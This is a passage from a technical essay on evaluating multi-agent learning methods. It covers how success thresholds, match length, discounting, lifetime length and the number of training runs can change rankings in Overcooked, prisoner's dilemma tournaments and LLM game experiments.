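At the threshold of 3 that Shcherbinin and colleagues list for this task, ippo succeeds four times as often. At 40, only peer_only succeeds. The mean also favours peer_only, but almost entirely because of one run that reached 117, in which the cooks delivered several soups per episode. The median is zero for all five methods, so it cannot distinguish them.

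Robust averages such as the interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, do not help here. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This normally protects well against outliers, but in this test the middle half of the runs scored zero with every method. Only the few runs in which the cooks learned to work together give any information about the methods, and the interquartile mean drops all of them.

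Which method is better depends on the use. Someone who can train only once and needs a team that makes at least some soup would prefer ippo, while someone who can train 25 times and keep the best team might prefer peer_only. But a single run is weak evidence that peer_only would produce another team as good, and the 4-to-1 difference in ippo's favor could also easily be chance. Shcherbinin and colleagues do not claim that peer-aware training beats ippo in this game, and they call the signal fragile.

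Their full experiment also counted successes in Overcooked automatically using an outdated threshold of 0 from a pilot stage. Any run with a score above zero therefore counted as a success, even if the cooks had only collected some of the small rewards for steps such as picking up an onion. Another method, handoff, had no run above 2.25, so its success rate at a threshold of 3 is zero, but its mean of 0.21 implies that at least three runs count as successes at a threshold of 0. The researchers disclose the error and rely on the means and the spread of scores instead.

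### Thresholds that everyone passes or nobody does

In three other tasks, the agents move around a plane and must cover landmarks or communicate. Scores are negative, and higher is better. With a threshold of −25 on the first task, all 25 runs of all five methods succeeded. With a threshold of −10 on another, no run succeeded, and the best run of any method scored −21.58. When every method has a success rate of 100%, or every method has a rate of 0%, the threshold could hide differences between them. Here the mean scores were also nearly equal, so the thresholds hid little.

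Moving the threshold into the range of the runs' scores might not have helped. On the first task, most ippo runs fail a threshold of −22 and most peer_only runs pass it, because the medians are −22.08 and −21.68. But the mean scores differ by only 0.21, and runs of the same method typically vary by about 0.75. When many runs have similar scores, a threshold among them can make a trivial difference look like the difference between success and failure.

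On the third task, where the threshold did fall within the range of the runs' scores, each method succeeded in 16 to 18 of 25 runs. The methods ranked differently by success rate than by mean score, which is unsurprising when the differences are so small.

### First crossing and final value

Scores change during training, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count a run as a success when it first crosses the threshold or only if its final score meets it. Shcherbinin and colleagues use the final score. In their test of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents started out choosing almost at random, so they sometimes cooperated by accident, and the median run first crossed the threshold at the first evaluation, after 512 steps. The agents later learned to defect, and every run of every method ended in mutual defection. Counting first crossings would have given a success rate of at least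 50%, instead of the 0% given by final scores.

If a single crossing of the threshold counts as success, noise can also produce false successes. Suppose a method's true score is below the threshold, but each evaluation has a 5% chance of landing above it. Evaluating every 25,000 steps during a million steps of training gives 40 evaluations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Methods that are evaluated more often would therefore appear to succeed more often.

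A similar mistake has distorted published rankings. Agarwal and colleagues compared DER and CURL, two algorithms for learning Atari games from little data. CURL's reported results used the best scores reached during training, while DER's used the scores at the end. CURL appeared to be better, but DER far exceeded CURL's reported results when Agarwal and colleagues scored it the same way. They consider it relatively safe to average scores over the last training episodes. For agents that alternate between phases of cooperation and defection, averaging the last few evaluations is also better than using only the last one. The time at which a run first crosses the threshold is still useful for measuring how quickly a method learns, provided that the evaluator also reports how many runs stayed above the threshold.

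Evaluating agents greedily, as Shcherbinin and colleagues do, can add a hidden threshold because each agent always takes its most probable action. In a game with two actions, an agent that would cooperate with probability 0.51 then always cooperates, and one at 0.49 always defects. Nearly identical agents can therefore split cleanly into cooperators and defectors. Sampling actions from the policy avoids this.

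### Plotting every threshold

Researchers often repeat the count with a few other thresholds to check whether the result holds. Shcherbinin and colleagues did this for a simple Stag Hunt in which each agent's policy is just its probability of hunting the stag. Peer-aware methods had reached cooperation in 42% of 100 runs, compared with 27% for other methods. The researchers tried five thresholds from 0.78 to 0.86, and the peer-aware methods stayed ahead at each one.

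This is reassuring, but it is a weak test because the range is narrow and the game has two stable equilibria at opposite extremes, where both players hunt the stag or both go for the hare. If runs settle near one or the other, few will score between 0.78 and 0.86, where moving the threshold could reclassify them. A sweep of the same relative width in Overcooked would have covered thresholds from about 2.85 to 3.15, shown ippo ahead throughout, and missed the reversal at 34.5. To be informative, a sweep should cover the whole range of scores that the runs reached.

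A performance profile plots F(τ), the fraction of runs that pass, for every threshold τ. Agarwal and colleagues adapted it from research on optimisation software. With N runs, the curve starts at 100% on the left, where every run passes, and falls by 1/N at each run's score until it reaches zero.

The same curve also gives several other summaries. The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. If no score is negative, the mean is the area under the curve. The optimality gap is the area above the curve and below the 100% line, from zero up to the target. One extreme run can change the mean a lot, but it can move the curve by no more than 1/N at any threshold. In Overcooked, the peer_only curve has a long tail at a height of 4% that ends at 117. The strip below that height, from zero to 117, has an area of 4.68, out of a total of 4.77 under the curve.

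If one method's success-rate curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first method stochastically dominates the second. It also has a higher mean score, so the evaluator can rank the two without defending any particular τ. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold and changes where they cross. The curves for ippo and peer_only cross at 34.5. From the listed threshold of 3 up to that point, ippo has at least as many successes as peer_only, and from 34.5 to 117, peer_only has one successful run and ippo has none. When curves cross, the evaluator should decide which range of scores matters for the intended use, or report that neither method is better overall.

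Which of two algorithms does better often depends on the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues found this when they compared Rainbow and IQN on 55 Atari games, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Rainbow had more runs above any threshold below 2, so it reached human level more often, but IQN had more runs above higher thresholds.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviews 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and recommends these profiles for the field. A profile removes the need to choose a threshold, but the result still depends on which tasks are included. In the paper's own comparison on 14 maps of the combat game StarCraft, the algorithm QMIX was ahead of its rival VDN, but the difference disappeared on a subset of six maps.

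They also limit their argument to teams that share a single reward. In a social dilemma each player has its own payoff, so the evaluator needs one profile for the joint payoff and another for the lower of the two payoffs. A rule with two conditions, such as POLA's, needs a profile for each condition. The evaluator can hold the limit on cooperation after a defection at 0.65 and vary the required reward from 0% to 100%, then hold the required reward at 80% and vary the limit. If POLA stays ahead of LOLA in both plots, the conclusion does not depend on either number.

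### Thresholds that come from the task

Sometimes the task itself defines success. In the StarCraft benchmark, a team either wins or loses a battle, so researchers report the win rate without choosing a cut-off. In Overcooked, an average of one delivered soup per episode would be a natural minimum, and a score of 3 corresponds to an average of less than one soup. Natural thresholds can still become uninformative. According to Gorsane and colleagues, the best reported win rates on most of the popular StarCraft maps were at or near 100% by 2021.

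In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for mutual defection is a natural threshold for each player, because always defecting guarantees at least that much. The naive learner that played DUOS does not reach this threshold, although the pair passes the 80% rule.

The payoffs also imply a limit for how often an agent may forgive. Suppose an agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. In POLA's game, the partner earns f − 1 a round by always cooperating and, in the long run, qf/2 by always defecting. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if

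q < 2 − 2/f.

This value is 0.18 at f = 1.1, 0.5 at f = 1.33 and 0.75 at f = 1.6. It also equals 1 − c/b, where c is the net cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. The same ratio determines where generous tit-for-tat lies in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*.

POLA's fixed limit of 0.65 is therefore too lenient in the first two games and stricter than necessary in the third. At f = 1.1, an agent with q = 0.6 would count as having found tit-for-tat, because it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and its probability of cooperating after a defection is below 0.65. But its partner would earn more by always defecting (0.33 a round) than by cooperating (0.10).

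Actual POLA agents are harder to exploit than this because they almost never cooperate after mutual defection. For such policies, the evaluator can skip the formula and directly measure whether a partner earns more by cooperating than by defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich's IncentC measures this, and its natural threshold is zero.

Many thresholds have no such basis, and some evaluations apply a second threshold to the results of the first. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) tested a model of reciprocity with 15,625 combinations of parameter values. They decided whether the model showed a given behaviour under each combination, then required a minimum share of combinations to show it. Cooperation emerged in 97.5% of combinations, above the required 85%. Forgiveness appeared in 87.9%, above the required 80%, although about 1,900 combinations did not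 show it. If Pant and Yu had required 90% for every behaviour, only forgiveness would have failed. These shares also depend on the range of parameter values, because the combinations come from a grid the researchers chose, not from repeated runs of one method.

When the task has no natural threshold, the evaluator can at least set one before seeing the results, as Lee and colleagues did with nearly all their pass marks for reproducing other methods. This prevents the evaluator from picking the threshold that makes their own method look best, but it does not make the threshold meaningful. Publishing the final score of every run takes little effort and lets readers apply their own thresholds.

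## Choosing the match length

The evaluator decides how many rounds a match lasts, what the players know about when it will end and, for learning agents, how many matches they learn from before a reset. Each of these choices can change which method ranks first, even if all scores are averages per round.

### Matches with a known last round

Players who know a match's length have no reason to cooperate, according to backward induction, an argument that works from the last round back to the first. Suppose a match has n rounds with the usual payoffs and the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A player who always cooperates earns 3n points. A player who defects only in the last round earns 5 points in that round instead of 3, and tit-for-tat has no later round in which to retaliate. That player finishes with 3n + 2 points and tit-for-tat with 3n − 3.

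If both players reason this way, both defect in the last round and earn 3n − 2 each. A player who starts defecting one round before the opponent then gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3 in that round and still getting 1 in the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players defect from the first round and earn n each. In a 20-round match, each player would earn 20 points instead of the 60 they would get if both always cooperated.

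Backward induction leads to defection in every round only if both players follow it. Tit-for-tat does not, because it copies its opponent's previous move. Defecting against it in the last two rounds scores 5 + 1 = 6, the same as cooperating in both, while cooperating in the second-to-last round and defecting in the last scores 3 + 5 = 8. The best response to tit-for-tat is therefore to defect only in the last round.

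A player who cooperates until the last round and then defects beats tit-for-tat by 5 points, whatever the length of the match. That is 0.5 points a round in a 10-round match, 0.25 in a 20-round match and 0.025 in a 200-round match. If one such player enters a tournament with nine tit-for-tat players, with n-round matches, it averages 3 + 2/n points a round and each of the others averages 3 − 1/(3n). It therefore comes first at every length, but its lead is 0.23 points a round with 10-round matches and 0.012 with 200-round matches. The ranking is the same in both cases, which is one reason to publish the scores as well.

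People only partly follow the argument. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, human cooperation in these games declines over the rounds, typically to 10–20% in the last one, where theory predicts zero. In the paper's own experiment, 25 language models played ten-round games. Some models cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Others still cooperated most of the time in round 10, when the opponent could no longer punish a defection, and others defected in every round.

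Such a collapse is obvious in a plot of cooperation by round, but it lowers the overall cooperation rate of a ten-round match by at most 10 percentage points.

### Hidden and random endings

An evaluator can discourage last-round defection by keeping the match length secret or ending the match at random. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches. The researchers hid the length from the players and excluded any strategy programmed to defect in the last round.

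Hiding the match length is less reliable with trained agents. If every training match lasts 200 rounds, an agent that can count rounds may learn when the match ends without being told. Some of the strategies that Harper and colleagues trained are neural networks that receive the round number as an input, so they could have learned the length. Any such learning apparently did not affect the top of the ranking, since the best strategies never defected first.

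A fixed length can also favour some kinds of agent over others. In the matrix games of Lee and colleagues, the policy that DUOS plays depends only on the outcome of the last round, so it cannot respond differently to the same outcome in round 19 than in round 2. SHAPER keeps its memory for the whole lifetime and could in principle count the 20 rounds. A random ending would remove this possible advantage.

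When the players are language models, the evaluator has to check what the prompt reveals about the match length. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a prisoner's dilemma with a hidden random length and a known upper limit. The code actually ran 15 rounds every time, and the prompt showed the current round number but nothing about when the game would end. The models cooperated in about 89–95% of choices through round 15, which the first version compared with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. The corrected version withdraws the comparison because the prediction applies only when players know which round is the last.

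Random endings have a different weakness, since players may misjudge the probability. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments in which each round had a 25% or a 75% chance of being the last. In the 75% tournament, Google's Gemini model calculated that a match would last four rounds on average and argued for cooperation on that basis. The correct average is 1/0.75, or 1.33 rounds. Four rounds is the average for the 25% tournament.

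This mistake changes which action is better. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation averages 12 points over a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, and steady defection averages 8. With a 75% chance, cooperation averages 4 and defection 5.33. An evaluator who saw only Gemini's cooperation, and not the arithmetic error in its stated reasoning, might conclude that it valued cooperation for its own sake.

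To test whether players cooperate differently when the last round is random than when it is fixed, the evaluator has to hold the average match length constant. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does this with language models. In some sessions the prompt gives the probability that play continues after each round, and in others it gives a fixed last round. Both kinds of session have the same expected number of rounds, so a difference in cooperation cannot come from one being longer on average.

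Matches with random endings vary widely in length. If play continues with probability 0.96 after each round, the mean length is 25 rounds, but half of all matches end within 17. About 4% last a single round and 13% last more than 50. When each pair of players plays only a few matches, a method can score higher or lower because of the lengths it happens to draw. Using the same drawn lengths for every pair, as Axelrod did in his second tournament, reduces this effect of luck.

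### The discount factor and the scored rounds

A discount factor γ corresponds to an average match length of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is 25 rounds at γ = 0.96. If the weights of all rounds add up to 1, round t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, and the rounds after round n together have weight γⁿ. At γ = 0.96, the rounds after round 20 have 44% of the total weight, and a match would need 74 rounds to cover 95% of the total weight.

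Lee and colleagues trained DUOS to maximise a discounted payoff with γ = 0.96 over an endless match, then scored it in the tournament on its undiscounted average over 20 rounds. They report this difference. The tournament score leaves out all rounds after the 20th, which carried 44% of the weight in the training objective.

A policy can be better on one objective and worse on the other. Consider an opponent that is slow to trust. It starts by defecting, and defects after any round in which the player defected. If the player cooperated while it defected, it switches to cooperation with a probability of 4%, and it then keeps cooperating for as long as the player does. The chance that it cooperates in round t with a player who always cooperates is 1 − 0.96ᵗ⁻¹. The average payoffs per round are:

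| Player's policy | Discounted, γ = 0.96 | Plain average over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.47 | 0.91 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent trained on the discounted payoff should learn to cooperate with this opponent, but would then score lower than always-defect in a 20-round evaluation. The ranking reverses even though the evaluation has no noise and neither policy changes.

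The example is artificial, and the mismatch matters much less when two policies settle into a fixed pattern within a few rounds. For instance, if they cooperate from the first round, both objectives give exactly 3. The effect is largest when one player accepts lower rewards early to get higher rewards later.

Checking for it takes little computation in matrix games, because researchers can calculate exactly both the discounted payoff and the average payoff over any number of rounds for two policies that remember only the last round. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) tests its method, Reciprocator, in the prisoner's dilemma with both the closed-form discounted solution and sampled matches of fixed length. An evaluator who reports only one of these should at least use the one the agents were trained on, or explain why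 not.

### How many rounds tit-for-tat needs

Match length can also reverse the ranking of two strategies that do not learn. One example is a tournament in which T tit-for-tat players and D always-defectors each play one match of n rounds against every other player.

A tit-for-tat player earns 3n from each of the other T − 1 tit-for-tat players. It earns n − 1 from each defector, because it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one. Its total is

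3n(T − 1) + D(n − 1).

A defector earns n + 4 from each tit-for-tat player, 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, and n from each of the other defectors. Its total is

T(n + 4) + n(D − 1).

Tit-for-tat's total is larger when

n > (D + 4T) / (2(T − 1)).

The numerator is how far tit-for-tat falls behind a defector by cooperating in the first round. It loses 1 point against each of the D defectors, and each defector collects 4 extra points from each of the T tit-for-tat players. The denominator is what tit-for-tat gains on a defector in every round, which is 2 points for each partner that cooperates with it, compared with mutual defection. Because the loss happens only once and the gain accumulates, tit-for-tat eventually overtakes defection as long as there are at least two tit-for-tat players.

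Here are each player's total points in two tournaments with ten players:

| Rounds per match | 3 tit-for-tat, 7 always-defect | 2 tit-for-tat, 8 always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 against 48 | 36 against 44 |
| 5 | 58 against 57 | 47 against 53 |
| 8 | 97 against 84 | 80 against 80 |
| 9 | 110 against 93 | 91 against 89 |
| 20 | 253 against 192 | 212 against 188 |

In a group of ten with three tit-for-tat players and seven defectors, tit-for-tat takes the lead between 4 and 5 rounds. With two tit-for-tat players and eight defectors, the strategies tie at 8 rounds, so an evaluator who picks 5 rounds to save computing time and another who picks 20 could publish opposite rankings of the same ten players. Two tit-for-tat players among 98 defectors would need more than 53 rounds to take the lead, and a single one never catches up.

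If the evaluator also counts a match between each player and a copy of itself, the minimum falls to (D + 4T)/(2T). In the tournament with two tit-for-tat players, the tie comes at 4 rounds instead of 8.

When matches end at random, the average length replaces n, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the tournament with two tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat leads on expected total points if the average match lasts more than 8 rounds, so the chance that a match ends after any given round must be below 12.5%.

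This holds only if the evaluator divides total points by total rounds. Many evaluators would instead average the points per round within each match, then average across matches. That gives a one-round match as much weight as a 100-round match, and always-defect does best in short matches. In the same tournament with a 4% chance of ending after each round, matches last 25 rounds on average, well above the minimum. Tit-for-tat leads by 1.19 to 1.04 points a round when the points are pooled, but always-defect leads by 1.12 to 1.10 when each match counts equally. A report of a tournament with random endings should therefore specify how its averages were calculated.

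### Fixed and random endings with 195 strategies

The largest test of match length comes from a collection of simulated tournaments that Glynatsi and Knight describe in a preprint and Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) analyse further in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. In each trial, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a library of 195. The same strategies played four tournaments: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with a random ending, and a noisy version of each, in which some actions were randomly flipped. The fixed length ranged from 1 to 200 rounds, and the chance of ending after each round ranged from 0 to 1. They repeated each tournament 10 to 100 times to smooth the scores.

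The preprint reports 45,686 tournaments in total, and the published version reports 45,600, from 11,400 trials. The leading strategies in noiseless tournaments of fixed length are the same in both.

To compare tournaments of different sizes, the researchers divided each strategy's rank, counted from 0, by the number of its opponents. A normalised rank of 0 means first place and 1 means last. They then ordered the strategies by median normalised rank across all the tournaments each entered.

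In matches of fixed length, strategies trained by machine learning did best. Ten of the top 15 came from the work of Harper and colleagues, and the highest-ranked strategy had a median normalised rank of 0.007. In matches with random endings, most of the preprint's top 15 strategies defected nearly all the time, and always-defect came second with a median normalised rank of 0.014.

The tournaments with an uncertain ending also had much shorter matches, so their results don't show that uncertainty itself favours defection. When the chance of ending after each round is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, half of the tournaments have matches that average fewer than two rounds, and nine in ten have matches that average fewer than ten. Matches of fixed length averaged about 100 rounds. As in the contest between tit-for-tat and always-defect, the matches with an uncertain ending were too short for cooperation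 to be worthwhile.

The results change when the analysis includes only random-ending tournaments in which the chance of ending was at most 0.1, of which there were a little over 1,100. Always-defect drops out of the top 15, and trained strategies return to the top, together with strategies that punish defection severely. The relation between cooperation and success changes as well:

| Tournaments without noise | Top three strategies | Correlation between cooperation rate and normalised rank |
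|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, 1 to 200 rounds | Evolved HMM 5, Evolved FSM 16, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | −0.32 |
| Random ending, any probability | Fortress4, Defector (always-defect), Better and Better | 0.71 |
| Random ending, probability at most 0.1 | Evolved FSM 16, Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, MEM2 | −0.06 |

A negative correlation means that strategies that cooperate more tend to finish nearer the top. The answer to whether cooperation helps a strategy rank higher is therefore a moderate yes, a strong no or neither, depending on which tournaments the researcher includes. The published version bases its main results on the restricted set because researchers commonly use low ending probabilities.

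Match lengths still differ after the probability is restricted, and half of the remaining tournaments have matches that average fewer than 20 rounds. Only four strategies are in the top 15 under both fixed lengths and restricted random endings, and some of the difference between the two rankings may still come from length. The data are public, so others could compare the random-ending tournaments with fixed-length tournaments of similar length.

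One difference does come from whether strategies know when the match will end. BackStabber and DoubleCrosser can read the match length when it is fixed, and they defect in the last two rounds. In noiseless tournaments of fixed length, BackStabber ranks 15th and DoubleCrosser 14th. In the published ranking for fixed lengths with a little noise, they rank 4th and 5th. Neither is in the top 15 under random endings, where they cannot tell which round is last. Defecting in the last two rounds earns no extra points against tit-for-tat, but it earns up to 4 points more than cooperating against opponents that do not retaliate immediately.

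### Rankings that settle late

One option is to make matches long enough that the ranking stops changing. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kretz, 2018) measured how long that takes. Kretz entered every deterministic strategy with a given amount of memory, so the result does not depend on which strategies were selected. For each number of rounds, Kretz recorded which strategy had the most points. Kretz then ran a second contest, repeatedly eliminating all strategies with below-average scores until only one remained or the remaining strategies tied.

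The table gives the number of rounds after which both sets of winners stopped changing when each strategy also played itself. Kretz tried 17 payoff matrices, including the standard one.

| What a strategy remembers | Number of strategies | Usual payoffs | Slowest payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last action | 8 | 4 rounds | 16 rounds |
| Opponent's last two actions | 128 | 215 rounds | 2,123 rounds |
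| Opponent's last three actions | 32,768 | 678 rounds | not settled after 30,000 |

Settling can take this long because an early lead may be large compared with the difference in steady points per round. If one strategy gains a one-off lead of L points and another earns d points more in each later round, the second catches up after L/d rounds. With thousands of strategies, some pairs near the top will earn almost the same steady points per round, so d is tiny and catching up takes many rounds. A late change of winner may therefore involve a negligible difference in points per round.

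In some cases the winner keeps changing no matter how long the match is. Deterministic strategies with limited memory eventually repeat the same cycle of actions, and the score depends on where in the cycle the match stops. For example, when tit-for-tat meets a copy of itself that opens with a defection, the two take turns defecting. Tit-for-tat is 5 points behind after every odd round and level after every even one. Kretz found that the winners alternated in a similar way with several of the payoff tables, so adding one round could change the result.

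Kretz warns that the results for three remembered actions are preliminary, since numerical errors could have affected such large totals. Kretz also thinks most published tournaments ran for long enough, because they had far fewer strategies. A practical check is to repeat a tournament with about 20 more rounds and again with about 20 fewer. This would reveal the reversals in the ten-player tournaments above if the original length was about 20, and it would reveal alternating winners if the new lengths include both odd and even numbers. It would miss a change that takes hundreds of rounds. If the players do not know or use the match length, an evaluator can record each player's running total in a single long match and plot the whole ranking against length.

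Sometimes match length makes almost no difference. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models to shape other language models while both were learning. They trained the models in 20-round matches, then tested the trained pairs in matches of 20, 50 and 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.97 points a round and its opponent 0.09 at both 50 and 100 rounds, and performance at 20 rounds was similar. Results in Chicken and in a zero-sum game were equally stable.

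The trained pairs had presumably settled into exploitation from the start of the match, so there was no early lead for a longer match to dilute, and the average per round would stay the same at any match length. This is good evidence that the exploitation was not an artefact of 20-round matches. But the researchers varied the length only after training, so the test does not show whether shaping would have succeeded if the opponent had learned from shorter or fewer matches.

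### The number of matches in a lifetime

For learning agents, the evaluator also has to choose the number of matches in a lifetime. The longer the lifetime, the more the result depends on how well a method eventually scores, rather than on how well it starts or how fast it learns. Suppose one method earns 2 points a round from the first match onwards, and a slower one earns 1 point a round for its first 20 matches and 2.5 after that. Over a lifetime of K matches, where K is above 20, the slower method averages 2.5 − 30/K points a round. It is behind at 50 matches, with 1.9, level at 60 and ahead at 100, with 2.2. An evaluator who scored only the last match would prefer the slower method for any lifetime of 21 matches or more.

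Lee and colleagues report tournament results after 10 and after 50 matches, both for the final version of DUOS and for an earlier version that had not yet trained against opponents designed to exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the earlier version ranked third after 10 matches and first after 50. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, it fell from second to fourth.

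In the prisoner's dilemma after 10 matches, the earlier version averaged 1.922 and the final version, which came first in its own tournament, averaged 1.945. This difference is well within the variation between training runs, so the earlier version's third place was probably not far from first. After 50 matches, the final version had a much clearer lead, with 2.18 against the runner-up's 1.96. In Matching Pennies, the earlier version's score barely changed with the longer lifetime, from 0.031 to 0.029, but it fell two places as other methods moved past it.

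Another comparison in the same paper shows that the leading method can depend on the number of episodes in a lifetime. Lee and colleagues trained a version of DUOS only against copies of itself and compared it with a version of M-FOS that also trained largely in self-play. In the Coin Game, M-FOS earned about the same from the first episode to the last. DUOS earned almost nothing in the first few episodes but started earning more per episode than M-FOS after the tenth. Over all 16 episodes, the two were nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.073 points per step. M-FOS would have been ahead with ten episodes, and DUOS would probably have led with more than 16, unless its rewards later fell.

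The lengths the methods trained for also matter. The training objective of DUOS averages its performance over lifetimes of 10, 25, 50 and 100 matches, which include both lengths used in the tournament. M-FOS trained for lifetimes of 100 matches and SHAPER for 50. Lee and colleagues also entered their own reconstruction of another shaping method, COALA-PG, which had trained for 20 matches of 10 rounds each. It came last in the prisoner's dilemma, and the change of format may have contributed.

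A model can score much lower when it is tested in a different format from the one it was trained in. Lee and colleagues tested a SHAPER model in the prisoner's dilemma after training in its original format, 100 matches of 100 rounds. It scored 3.63 points a round in that format but only 2.67 in the tournament's format of 50 matches of 20 rounds. Models they trained in the tournament's format averaged 2.97. Because both lengths changed at once, we can't tell how much of the loss came from shorter matches and how much from fewer matches. Also testing 100 matches of 20 rounds and 50 matches of 100 rounds would separate the two effects.

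Some methods, such as Reciprocator, need a long lifetime to work. Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its opponent has helped or harmed it. It receives an extra training reward for helping the opponent when the balance is positive and for harming it when the balance is negative. The opponent then has to learn from its own payoffs that helping is worthwhile, which takes many updates. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately update the estimates behind this balance slowly, because an opponent could manipulate estimates that responded immediately to each change in its behaviour.

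Lee and colleagues report that in Zhou and colleagues' own Coin Game experiments, Reciprocator's effect on opponents appears after about 25 episodes. Lifetimes in the tournament lasted 16 episodes, and Reciprocator came last of five methods. That result is weak evidence about how well Reciprocator shapes opponents, because each lifetime ended before shaping would be expected to show, but it is better evidence about how Reciprocator performs when it has little time. Lee and colleagues flagged the problem and recalculated the scores without Reciprocator, which left the order of the other four methods unchanged.

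The number of matches is also a poor measure of how much experience agents get. In the matrix games, Reciprocator plays 2,048 practice matches per update, and these do not count towards its score. In the Coin Game, each episode is 512 games played in parallel. Agents in two papers that both report "25 episodes" may therefore have trained on very different amounts of data.

The opponent's learning rate matters for the same reason. A shaper benefits only when its opponent changes, and an opponent that takes larger steps changes more in each match. In Lee and colleagues' tournaments, the naive learner's step size was 25, whereas the naive learners that DUOS met in training had step sizes of at most 10. DUOS therefore had more opportunity to shape its opponent in fifty matches than it would have had against a slower learner. An evaluator who varies the number of matches should also vary the opponent's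 learning rate, and plot the score after every match so that readers can see when the lead changes.

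## Choosing the number of training runs

Two training runs of the same method can settle in different equilibria, so one run is only one sample from the distribution of outcomes the evaluator wants to describe. Foerster and colleagues made 50 runs, Zhao and colleagues made 20, and Lee and colleagues made five for some methods and three for another. Training is usually the part of an evaluation that takes the most compute, so it is tempting to train a few agents and play many matches with each.

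### Runs and matches

If a method has S training runs and each run plays M matches, the variance of its mean score is

σ_run²/S + σ_match²/(S·M).

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of true average scores across runs, and σ_match is the standard deviation of scores across matches within one run. Playing more matches shrinks only the second term.

Suppose half of a method's runs learn to cooperate and average 1, while the other half learn to defect and average 0. Then σ_run is 0.5. If σ_match is 0.2, the standard error of the mean score is:

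| Training runs | Matches per run | Total matches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.10 |

Thirty matches from 30 runs give a much more precise mean than 30,000 matches from three runs. An evaluator who treats the 300 matches in the second row as independent results would calculate a standard error of 0.03, about a ninth of the correct value.

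The same formula gives the number of matches to play per run. If one training run takes as much computing time as C matches, playing (σ_match/σ_run)·√C matches per run gives the most precise result for a fixed total computing time. With the numbers above and C = 10,000, that is 40 matches, and any further computing time is better used for another run.

A "±" in a table may describe variation within a single run, so readers should check what it measures. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated 80 agents on a network while a language model chose messages to push them towards cooperating. Their main table gives the agents' autonomy score as 0.867 ± 0.008 when the language model had no restrictions. The 0.008 is the standard deviation over the last 15 time steps of one simulation. When they repeated the simulation with five random seeds, the mean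 was 0.892, about three of those standard deviations higher.

### Seeds and settings

A training seed is different from an evaluation seed, which fixes the random draws in a match played after training, such as the starting positions. Papers often call both "seeds", so "20 seeds" may mean 20 trained agents or one agent in 20 matches.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to cook in Overcooked with partners of varying skill. They tested each agent with many partners, using 10 or 20 seeds, but these seeds only changed the starting state. For each kitchen layout and type of agent, the results come from one trained agent. Confidence intervals calculated over such tests cover how much that agent's score varies with its partner and starting state, but not how much scores vary between training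 runs.

When runs use different learning rates or other settings, the overall success rate doesn't show how much cooperation depends on the setting. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs cooperate, with ten runs at each of ten learning rates. The method might cooperate a fifth of the time at every learning rate, or always at two of them and never at the other eight. In the second case, using either of those two learning rates gives a success rate of 100%. The evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by making several runs at each setting and reporting the settings separately.

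*Coopetition-Gym v1* reports that an algorithm called IPPO often stopped exploring and settled on taking nothing of the shared value for itself. To check whether a poor setting was responsible, the researchers tried four strengths of the reward for exploration, from 0.005 to 0.20. Most training seeds still ended the same way at every strength, so the default of 0.01 was not the cause.

Tuning with only a few runs per setting can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 settings with three runs each, and every run has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one setting succeeds in all three runs is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. The evaluator should therefore choose the settings using one group of training seeds and report results from different seeds.

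### What three runs can establish

Three successes in three runs sound convincing, but a method that succeeds only half the time will produce them once in eight attempts. The usual textbook interval for a proportion fails here, because it has zero width when every run succeeds. The Wilson interval does not have this problem. For a success rate p̂ over n runs it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

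with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every run succeeds, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). For three runs this gives an interval from 44% to 100%. It rises to 57% for five runs, 72% for ten and 93% for 50. An evaluator who wants to show that a method succeeds more than 90% of the time needs at least 35 runs without a failure.

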